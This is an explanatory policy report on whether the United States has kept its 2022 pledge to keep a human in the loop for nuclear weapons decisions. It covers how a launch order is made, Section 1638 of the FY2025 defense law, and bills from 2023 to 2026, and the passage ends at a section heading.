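# Human control over US nuclear weapons decisions: has the American pledge held since 2025?

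## How a US nuclear order is made and where AI could enter

Only the President can order the United States to use nuclear weapons, a step US policy documents call nuclear employment. Satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and launch crews inform that decision or carry it out, and computers have long done part of this work. In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" in both informing and executing the President's decision. It is hard to judge whether the pledge has held since January 2025 without knowing the steps between a warning and a launch, because artificial intelligence (AI) could enter at several of them and would matter far more at some than at others.

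### Sole authority and NC3

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision on atomic weapons to the President. Sole authority rests mainly on policy tradition, and the legal argument for it is usually based on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

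The President relies on nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3: the sensors, people, aircraft, satellites, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support his decision and carry the order. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions for it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. The main NC3 command post is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. A second is at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces. Two types of aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the posts on the ground.

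No outsider seems to have an exact count of the systems that make up US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate of 250 individual systems, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gives "more than 200" and calls the whole a "system of systems". The Pentagon therefore has no single machine in which it could install or ban AI, and a promise about NC3 has to cover a couple of hundred programs with different owners.

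### From warning to launch

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman land-based missiles, worked out a timetable for responding to a large Russian missile attack, the case that shaped the system. The times below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). They are one expert's estimate, and the real procedures are secret.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
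|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust and send the data to the warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the President and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
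| 10–17 | The President deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The President names an option and proves his identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon command center writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

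Officials prepare much of a nuclear order before any missile is launched. The President issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners at Strategic Command then pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting options go into a "black book" that stays near the President. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense, planners simplified it so much that a former military aide to Bill Clinton, whom Knight-Boyle cites, compared it to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

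Warning begins with the satellites. Ground stations process their data and pass it to Strategic Command, the Pentagon and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian organization. The US Department of Defense breaks the work into four steps. Sensors collect and report events; staff correlate these with intelligence; warning officers check automated displays against voice calls to the sensor sites; and commanders assess the likelihood that an attack is in progress. The assessment for North America combines the sensor data with the personal judgment of NORAD's commander.

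The main technical safeguard is the requirement for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. Human analysts also consider whether an attack makes sense given the state of the world, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), which the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the Pentagon at the demand of Congress. But the radars would not detect an attack until about minute 10, after the President had been briefed on the satellite evidence, so he could order a launch before they had confirmed it.

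Duty officers and advisers normally confer first, often without the President, and many of these conferences end when someone identifies the signal as false. In a sudden massive attack, the duty officers would bring him in at once. Other senior advisers join if they can get on the line in time, and in Blair's account they only listen unless the President asks for their views. When he wants to discuss strike options, the Pentagon command center opens a formal decision conference. He can choose from the black book, wait, or ask for a new option. Strategic Command can draft a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but one with hundreds of weapons would take too long in a crisis of this kind.

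A military aide follows the President everywhere with a briefcase known as the football. Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment among its contents, alongside the war plans, but a caption to a photograph of a retired football in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says the contents do not include communications gear. The card with the President's codes, known as the "biscuit", proves to the command center that the caller is the President but does not unlock any weapon.

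Officers at the command center then turn the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews check its authentication codes against codes from their own safes. For land-based missiles, the last human step is a vote by the crews. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the selected missiles launch when any two crews turn their keys, so the other three crews could refuse without stopping the launch. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, including the captain. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

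A President could also start the process when no attack is under way. The order would go through the same command center, but without the time pressure of an incoming attack, so officers there could ask what was happening and call in his advisers. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the officer's duty in that situation is to ask for more information rather than to refuse.

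### The pressure to launch before warheads land

Russian missiles take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Land-based American missiles sit in fixed silos, so a large attack could destroy them on the ground. The United States therefore keeps the option of firing these missiles after an enemy has launched but before its warheads arrive, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes as "Launch Under Attack". The Minuteman force stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended (National Security Archive, 2019). According to Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the launch procedure takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

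That leaves the President under ten minutes, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service. Blair's timetable has about seven. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows "at best 2-3 minutes", after subtracting the time needed to confirm that the attack is real and to launch the missiles. These figures depend on when the counting starts, and none of them covers the worst case. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, about 15 minutes, and in Blair's sequence the President does not give his order until minute 17.

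Experts disagree about how much this time pressure would determine a President's decision. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina have written that US policy pushes the President toward launching under attack. Chambers and colleagues reject the idea that the process leads automatically to a launch. In their account, a President moves back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, launching is an option rather than the default, and submarines at sea would survive to retaliate later. They think a massive American launch against no threat is extremely unlikely. They worry more about a President in the middle of a war misreading what the enemy has done or intends.

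Their argument about what the procedures permit is persuasive, but it doesn't lengthen the half hour. It also matters for AI, because a person's chance to check a machine's work varies so much with the scenario. In a regional war that drifts toward nuclear use, staff might have days to question a computer's assessment or a draft strike plan. In Blair's scenario, the warning teams have about three minutes from the first detection to their first report.

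### In, on and out of the loop

The pledge's vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action until a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without human authorization or oversight.

The Arms Control Association, in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, quotes the definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2012, under which a human is in the loop if a weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". This describes a drone operator with a truck on the screen, but it fits a President badly because he picks from a list of options whose specific targets planners chose long before. Most of NC3 also engages no targets. A program that sorts radar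 tracks would raise no difficulty under the definition, yet it could determine what the President believes is happening.

The definition also assumes one operator, but the nuclear chain has many people: the analyst, NORAD's commander, the President, the officers who write the message, and the crews with their keys. If software replaced only the analyst, a human would still be in the loop for the launch, but whether that was true for the warning would depend on what the remaining people could still see and check. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition that would settle this.

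Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, raised a harder example in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In his scenario, set thirty years from now, the President approves "option 1A" and autonomous systems already in the region find and strike their targets by themselves. The President would have decided to use nuclear weapons, but nobody would have authorized the individual strikes. Vaddi stressed that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now. Still, a system like this could satisfy a promise about the President's decision and fail the Pentagon's test for weapons.

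### What kind of automation

"AI" covers very different kinds of software, and some NC3 automation is not AI as the term is usually used today. Rule-based automation follows conditions written by programmers, such as launching missiles if two crews in a squadron vote to launch. Engineers can read these rules, which fail mainly in cases nobody foresaw. Machine-learning software derives its own rules from examples. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators face fewer false tracks. Any such program has the weakness that it must learn from tests, other launches and simulations, because there is no data from a real nuclear attack on the United States.

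Large language models are machine-learning systems that train on huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. They could summarize intelligence, answer a commander's questions or draft options, but their output can read well and still be wrong. Vaddi imagines such a role for a "frontier model", one of the most capable general systems, which would be built into NC3 to combine intelligence and battlefield reports faster than a staff could.

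Warning has long been partly automatic. Computers process the satellite data, drive the displays and predict where warheads will fall, and no analyst sees the raw data. Agahi calls the existing systems semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the results. It therefore makes little sense to read the American pledge as a promise that a person does every step. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who spoke alongside Vaddi in *Nukes and AI*, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects large benefits for detection. He wants to reserve the decision on use for the President.

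### Four test cases

Four imagined uses of AI, A to D, make it easier to say what a given promise or law would allow.

In case A, software between the sensors and the warning teams filters warning data before a person sees them. It does this in the first four minutes of Blair's timetable and again from minute 10, when the radar data arrive. If the program wrongly keeps a false track, analysts and a second type of sensor could still catch the error. Wrongly deleting a real track is harder to catch because the analyst may never see it, though the other sensors may still pick it up.

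Case B is software that drafts strike options. Planners could use it in peacetime to revise the black book, or in a crisis, when the President asks for an option the book lacks. Vaddi suggests that a program might identify targets that other weapons have already destroyed, or that matter little for the President's political aim. In the half-hour scenario there would be hardly any time to draft new options, so AI could do little more than rank or present existing ones. Case B matters most in a slower war, where the President would still choose, but from a list whose contents and order came partly from software.

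In case C, software relays a President's order between minutes 17 and 22, from when he speaks to the command center until the crews accept the message. Machines already carry the signal, so the question is whether they should also confirm the President's identity, compose the message and check that it is genuine, as officers do now. People can make mistakes here too. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent on a practice launch order as a real one.

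Case D is a launch without a President's order, so it has no place on the chain. The President's sole authority forbids any general to launch on their own. For a program to cause such a launch today, it would have to forge a message that the crews accept, or somebody would have to remove the crews. A partial precedent is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which was meant to send a retaliatory order even if an attack had killed the leadership. McGuire and Vaddi both insist that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire is much less sure about later decisions. Once nuclear weapons are flying, he expects leaders to delegate, and he thinks AI might then make many decisions, "potentially even including employment decisions".

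## What the United States had promised by January 2025

The United States made its fullest promise of human control in one sentence of the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (NPR). Recent administrations have used these reviews to set out nuclear policy formally and publicly. The sentence promises that the United States will "in all cases" keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start and stop using nuclear weapons. Officials and advisers wrote several other versions between 2021 and 2024, some much narrower, so a statement made after January 2025 could match one of the narrow versions and still fall short of the NPR.

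### How the pledge came to be written

The proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, urged the government to state publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The commissioners wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) and wanted American diplomats to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They presented the rule as existing policy, citing a 2020 Pentagon handbook under which any nuclear use requires the President's explicit authorization.

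The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought them useful anyway. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties end up worse off because neither can trust the other. A government that suspects its rival of automating its nuclear command has a reason to automate its own. A public promise from the rival might reduce that suspicion, though perhaps not by much if the promise can't be verified. The commissioners also conceded in a footnote that an agreement would probably not sway leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who spoke on ChinaTalk, thinks Russia automated part of its system for this reason.

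The commissioners' recommendation covered only the authorization of nuclear use. They wanted AI to help before that decision, with early warning, launch detection, and combining data from several sensors to weed out false detections.

McGuire had worked with the commission, and in mid-2021 he suggested at the White House that the government promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea "weird" and asked why anyone would do such a thing. He says the sentence got into the NPR almost because those officials had "bigger fish to fry". But Pranay Vaddi, his former colleague, recalls that the drafters and the leaders who approved the review wanted language about AI in it. Both men were describing their own administration's work years later. If McGuire is right, the Pentagon may not have weighed every word, which is a reason to be careful about drawing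 fine distinctions from the wording.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already agreed on much of the NPR's wording by 29 July 2022, when they promised in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. They wrote the paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and offered the promise as one of several steps the conference might endorse. Vaddi recalls that Britain and France adopted their versions after the American one, but the joint paper came out about three months before the public NPR. Officials in all three governments presumably read the phrase closely, so it seems safe to take the word "informing" literally.

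The three governments described their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy". That is clearly true of the President's authorization, but there is little evidence of an older American promise about informing him. The 2018 NPR very probably contains no such pledge. The commissioners asked for one in the next review, and they cited the handbook, not the 2018 review, as proof of existing policy. Vaddi calls the 2022 sentence a first among the five nuclear powers the NPT recognizes. He may be overstating this, because the Arms Control Association reports that Britain had promised "human political control" of its own weapons in June 2022.

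### Where the sentence stands in the review

The pledge comes at the end of a paragraph in the NPR about unintended escalation through the accidental or unauthorized use of a weapon. It is not among the nine main decisions that the Department of Defense lists near the beginning of the document, which include retiring a gravity bomb and cancelling a sea-launched cruise missile. It also does not appear under the heading "Declaratory Policy", which covers what the government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons.

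The rest of that paragraph consists of reassurances. Land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, procedural and technical safeguards protect against a mistaken launch, and redundant sensors help give the President time to deliberate. The United States can launch its missiles while under attack but does not rely on doing so. The pledge comes immediately after these reassurances. It doesn't mention AI, so it applies to any kind of automation, including the rule-based kind that NC3 has long used. The verb "maintain" suggests that the drafters considered the existing human role sufficient and wanted to preserve it.

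Nine pages later, the review calls for "advanced decision support technology" in NC3. Decision support means software that sorts data, makes forecasts or drafts options for a person who then decides. The review does not connect this plan with the pledge, and its drafters evidently saw no conflict between the two.

### What the words cover

The words "in all cases" allow no exceptions. They come right after the passage on launching under attack, so they must cover the half-hour scenario. They would also cover a war in which nuclear weapons had already exploded, which is hard to reconcile with what McGuire, who helped bring about the sentence, expects of AI at that stage.

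The phrase "all actions critical to" is much looser. The NPR does not define a critical action or say who decides which actions qualify. The more plausible reading is that an action is critical if a mistake in it could change what the President believes or what the forces do, but the Pentagon would still decide which actions in its own systems meet that test. A stricter reading would cover every step within the five functions of NC3, which the NPR calls "essential". Under that reading, the United States would have been in breach on the day it published the review, because warning was already partly automatic.

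The words "informing and executing" take the pledge well beyond what the commission had recommended, because they cover the work before and after the President's decision. For "informing" to mean anything, it must require a human besides the President. If his own presence were enough, even a fully automated warning system would comply as long as he gave the final order, and the drafters could have left the word out. "Executing" bears on Vaddi's "option 1A" example, in which autonomous systems carry out the strikes. Striking the target is surely critical to executing the President's decision, so the pledge appears to require a human there too, though Vaddi treats this as an open question for the future.

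The last phrase refers to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear employment. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, so terminating presumably means holding back the remaining weapons. The phrase does not mention decisions made between initiating and terminating. A second or third strike might count as a new decision to initiate nuclear employment or as a continuation of the first. The three-power paper avoids this ambiguity because it covers all decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment".

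The pledge also requires only "a human". It does not specify how many people must be involved, what rank they must hold, or how much time they must have to check the machine's output.

### The four test cases under the 2022 pledge

In case A, a warning filter that ranks or labels tracks and leaves the rest visible easily fits the pledge. A filter that deletes tracks automatically is harder to defend, because no person authorizes the deletion and the President may lose part of his warning if the track was a real missile. Read literally, the pledge would forbid this whenever the deletion is critical. The history of the text supports a less strict reading, since the NSCAI commissioners wanted AI to help eliminate false detections. The drafters would probably have accepted such a filter if analysts and a second type of sensor could still catch its errors.

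Whether the pledge permits Case B, in which software drafts strike options, depends on when the drafting happens. In peacetime, a draft would pass through planners and lawyers, and under the NPR the Secretary of Defense would have to approve it, so the pledge permits this use. In a crisis, a program might send the President a new option that no planner had examined. He would still choose, but no human would have been in the loop for informing him, so this use would break the pledge.

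The pledge is stricter for case C, relaying the President's order. It would not allow software to confirm the President's identity and compose the launch message without an officer, because few actions are more critical to executing his decision. Having crews turn the launch keys would not be enough, because the pledge covers "all" critical actions and so requires a human at the earlier ones too.

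The wording covers case D, a launch without a President's order, only indirectly. The sentence concerns only informing and executing the President's decisions, and a program that launched on its own would not be executing any such decision. The sentence can't reasonably be read as permitting such a launch, but the clearest barriers to case D are the President's sole authority and the safeguards against unauthorized launch described in the same paragraph. The commission's simpler formula, that only humans can authorize nuclear use, would have ruled out case D directly but left A, B and most of C open.

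### Taking the pledge abroad

In February 2023 the State Department tried to get other states to adopt the American position. At a conference in The Hague, it presented a draft political declaration on the military use of AI. One clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, used almost the same words as the three-power paper, but changed "will" to "should" and addressed all states. A senior State Department official told reporters that any state signing the declaration would agree to involve humans in any potential use of nuclear weapons, according to Defense One (2023).

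The clause required human involvement, which is compatible with using a great deal of software. Some coverage made it sound like a ban on AI. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described it as keeping the technology from "any involvement" in nuclear weapons employment.

The United States had removed the nuclear clause from the declaration by November 2023. None of the ten measures in the final text, reprinted in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023), mentions nuclear weapons. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) explain that the United States removed the clause because consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear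 weapons needed "much more discussion". US policy, which already included the commitment, did not change. The declaration had 32 endorsing states at the start of November 2023 and 58 a year later. It is impossible to say whether the nuclear clause would have deterred many of them.

The final declaration still has some bearing on NC3. It recommends that senior officials oversee AI with high-consequence applications, that operators be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that states train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who worked on the text, and Jenks say that it applies to decision support and to software that combines intelligence data, which would include much of cases A and B. However, a state could follow all of these good-practice recommendations without keeping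 a human involved in any particular decision. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, welcomed the revised declaration but urged Washington to double its efforts on human control of nuclear weapons.

The missing clause reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and then repeats the wording of the three-power paper. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. The Blueprint was non-binding, although the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes China's decision sound like the rejection of a treaty.

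Two months later, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", wording that leaves out the steps of informing and executing that decision. Congress also endorsed a version of the principle in its defense law for fiscal year 2025.

### Who could undo the promises

Apart from the clause in the defense law, all of these texts were political statements or advice. Courts could not enforce them, and nobody had the right to send inspectors to examine NC3 systems.

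| Text | Who issued it | Whom it bound | How it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation of 2021 | NSCAI, an advisory commission | Nobody | The government could ignore it |
| Three-power paper, July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | The three governments, politically | Any of them could disown it |
| NPR sentence, October 2022 | The Department of Defense | The executive branch, as policy | The President could change the policy, or a new review could replace it |
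| Political declaration, November 2023 | The United States, with other states' endorsement | Endorsing states, politically, with no nuclear clause | An endorsing state could withdraw |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | The Seoul summit | Endorsing states, politically | An endorsing state could withdraw |

The NPR had the most practical weight, because the department that wrote it also runs most of NC3, but it was also easy to replace. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023) notes that the 2022 review superseded the guidance in the 2018 one. For example, the first Trump administration introduced the sea-launched cruise missile program in 2018, and the Biden administration canceled it in 2022. A later administration could cancel the pledge just as openly, or it could publish a review that doesn't mention the pledge. Nobody outside the government would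 then know for certain whether it still applied.

The Arms Control Association's list of American statements on the subject omits the Pentagon's November 2024 report on nuclear employment strategy, which would have been a natural place to repeat the pledge before the change of administration. The omission is weak evidence that the report lacks the pledge, because the list also omits the February 2023 draft, which certainly had the nuclear clause.

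It is also unclear how far the pledge had become an instruction to the people who plan nuclear operations. The NPR said that the government would update its guidance on nuclear employment in line with the new policy. That guidance, which the President approves, is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a rule about humans in the loop.

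## What Congress has written into law

Unlike the President's nuclear guidance, the law on AI and nuclear weapons is public. Congress set out its position in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. The act took effect in December 2024, a few weeks before the change of administration. No later act seems to go further, although a Senate committee approved an actual prohibition in June 2026.

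### What Section 1638 contains

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the short section in full. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion, in which Congress saw opportunities for AI to help protect strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient so as to reduce collateral damage, and model how nuclear weapons function. Congress added that the government must take "particular care" that these tools do not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

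The second part is a statement of policy that AI efforts "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers the functionality of weapons systems, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. A positive human action is a deliberate act, such as turning a launch key, that a person must take before the next step can happen.

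Section 1638 does not define AI or nuclear safeguards, put any official in charge, or require a briefing or report. Other laws require the Pentagon to report on its plans for nuclear command and control, but under Section 1638 it could give AI a task in NC3 without telling anyone.

The verb is also weak, because legislators who want to impose a duty usually write "shall" or "may not", and here they wrote "should not". The word "compromise" describes a result, so an official who used software instead of an officer to check launch messages could argue that it strengthens the safeguard by making fewer mistakes. That argument fails for the third item, where Congress wanted to protect the human action itself.

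The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* overstates the section, saying it directs that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase Congress did not use. Encode, an advocacy group that says it helped develop the provision, stays closer to the text in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. It interprets the section as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while humans keep the final authorization.

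### What a statement of policy does

A statement of policy declares what US policy is but does not by itself forbid an act or set a penalty. Courts generally use such statements to interpret binding provisions, not to create enforceable duties. An officer who approved a system that conflicted with Section 1638 would face no punishment under it, and it is hard to think of anyone who could sue. The section's influence is mostly inside the government. Pentagon lawyers can cite it when they review a program, and members of Congress can ask a witness how the program complies and cut its budget if the answer does not satisfy them.

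The section's advantage over the 2022 pledge is that a President cannot withdraw it alone. Section 1638 has no expiry date, so it remains law unless Congress repeals or amends it. It therefore applied to the Trump administration from the first day, whatever officials said or did not say about human control. The Arms Control Association still listed it among American commitments in July 2026.

A statute of this kind stays in force whether or not anyone acts on it. The fact that it is still law shows that Congress has not changed its mind, but it is poor evidence of how the executive branch has behaved since January 2025.

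### The four test cases under Section 1638

The law falls furthest short of the pledge in Case A, software that filters warning data. Congress left out the pledge's word "informing" and listed early warning among the promising uses of AI. The requirement for two independent types of sensor is arguably a nuclear safeguard, so a filter that undermined it would violate the policy. That depends on whether the three items Congress named are examples or a complete list, and the wording fits both readings.

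The law restricts case B, the drafting of strike options, even less. Congress named planning as a benefit of AI, and drafting comes before the President's decision, so it is not part of executing that decision. The pledge rules out sending the President an unexamined option in a crisis, but doing so would not clearly conflict with Section 1638.

The statute gives the most protection to Case C, relaying the President's order, because both the validation of communications and the principle of positive human actions apply to it. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet quotes the section with an ellipsis in place of the validation of communications, so anyone who relies on the fact sheet will underestimate how much Congress covered. The statute still does not require a person at every step. If software composed the launch message and crews still turned their keys, the Pentagon could say that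 positive human actions remained, which would not be a defense under the pledge.

For case D, a launch without a President's order, the clause on human action has the same gap as the pledge, because it covers only the carrying out of a President's decision. The broader wording on nuclear safeguards fills this gap fairly well, since a program able to launch by itself would plainly compromise those safeguards through the functionality of a weapons system. Unlike the pledge, however, the law applies only to "artificial intelligence efforts", and a rule-based launcher might not count as AI.

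### The fiscal 2026 act

President Trump signed the next NDAA on 18 December 2025. *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026), by Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association, reviews the act's nuclear provisions and mentions no clause on AI. The act requires the United States to keep at least 400 land-based missiles available and gives the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials, more power to review the armed services' plans and budgets.

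The act's AI provisions focus on other matters. The most notable, according to the Institute for Law & AI, are a framework for assessing AI models, a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, rules on security and testing, and an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. That committee of senior leaders is to study the military implications of the most advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Its members could choose to examine nuclear command. Neither account describes a new rule on AI in NC3, though both could have missed a minor provision in an act this long.

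### Bills for a binding ban

Members of Congress proposed a ban before they settled for a statement of policy. In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, a Senate bill that would have barred federal funding for a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control". The ban also covered selecting nuclear targets, according to AGORA's summary of the bill (2023). The House version had 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's entry on the bill (2023). Neither version got out of committee, and both died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

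A ban on funds constrains officials more than a declaration does, because those who spend money for a purpose Congress has barred risk breaking federal spending law. However, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* defines an autonomous weapons system as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, according to BillTrack50's summary (2023). A computer that fired missiles at targets planners had chosen years earlier arguably does not select them. The sponsors presumably meant to cover such a system, but a lawyer could dispute whether the definition does.

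Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

Sen. Slotkin's bill is in one respect stricter than the 2022 pledge, which requires only that a human be present. The bill might require the Pentagon to keep AI out of the transmission of a launch order even if officers check every step. It does not restrict AI in warning or planning. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), defends the ban by saying that the decision to launch belongs to the Commander in Chief and not to machines. The bill itself uses the word "execution", which is slightly different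 from the decision to launch.

In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the only one of these measures that clearly covers AI used to inform nuclear decisions. Her bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would class any AI use relating to nuclear command, control and communications as a "high-consequence" application, which would include AI that filters warnings. She also wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Responsible Statecraft reported that she planned to offer parts of the bill as an amendment to the NDAA.

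### The fiscal 2027 bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a partial step on 10 June 2026. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, S. 4784, would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang traces the text mainly to a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its initial draft. Slotkin had told NOTUS, for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that inclusion at that stage meant the two parties agreed. The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons.

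The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. It also used "decision" where Slotkin's bill uses "execution", which changes the result for case C.

| Text | Legal form | A: filtering warning data | B: drafting strike options | C: relaying the order | D: launch without an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Policy statement, in force | Probably allowed | Allowed | Discouraged if it weakens human action or validation | Contrary to policy |
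| 2023 Markey bill | Ban on funds, lapsed | Allowed | Barred if software selects targets without human control | Probably allowed | Barred, with a dispute over preset targets |
| 2026 Slotkin bill | Ban on use, in committee | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Ban on use, not enacted | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |

The committee draft has more legal force than Section 1638 but covers a narrower subject. If Congress enacted it, both would apply, and Section 1638 would still be the text to consult on how an order is transmitted. Searching for the clause by number could lead to the wrong text, because Bill Sponsor's copy of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also has a Section 1638, on protecting log-ins against phishing.

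The House bill, H.R. 8800, defers more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its directive on autonomous weapons and military AI but leaving most of the content up to it, according to *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (Liang 2026). Another provision could matter more for the pledge. Existing law requires the President to report to Congress on nuclear employment strategy 60 days before carrying out changes that follow a Nuclear Posture Review (NPR). Liang explains that the House committee proposed requiring the report after any "similar" evaluation because the Trump administration decided against a full NPR and the Pentagon is reviewing strategy internally. The report would not have to mention human control, but it would give Congress an occasion to ask about it.

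The reports accompanying the two bills add little. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) highlights a House request for an account of the Pentagon's work on arms control and risk reduction, and a Senate request for a briefing on risk-reduction measures involving Russia and China. Officials could discuss human control of nuclear weapons in response to either request, but neither requires them to.

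The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its own bill to the floor, which required 60. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If they fail, both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 and Congress will have to start again, with Democrats controlling both chambers after winning them in the November elections. Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee.

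### Whether Congress should go further

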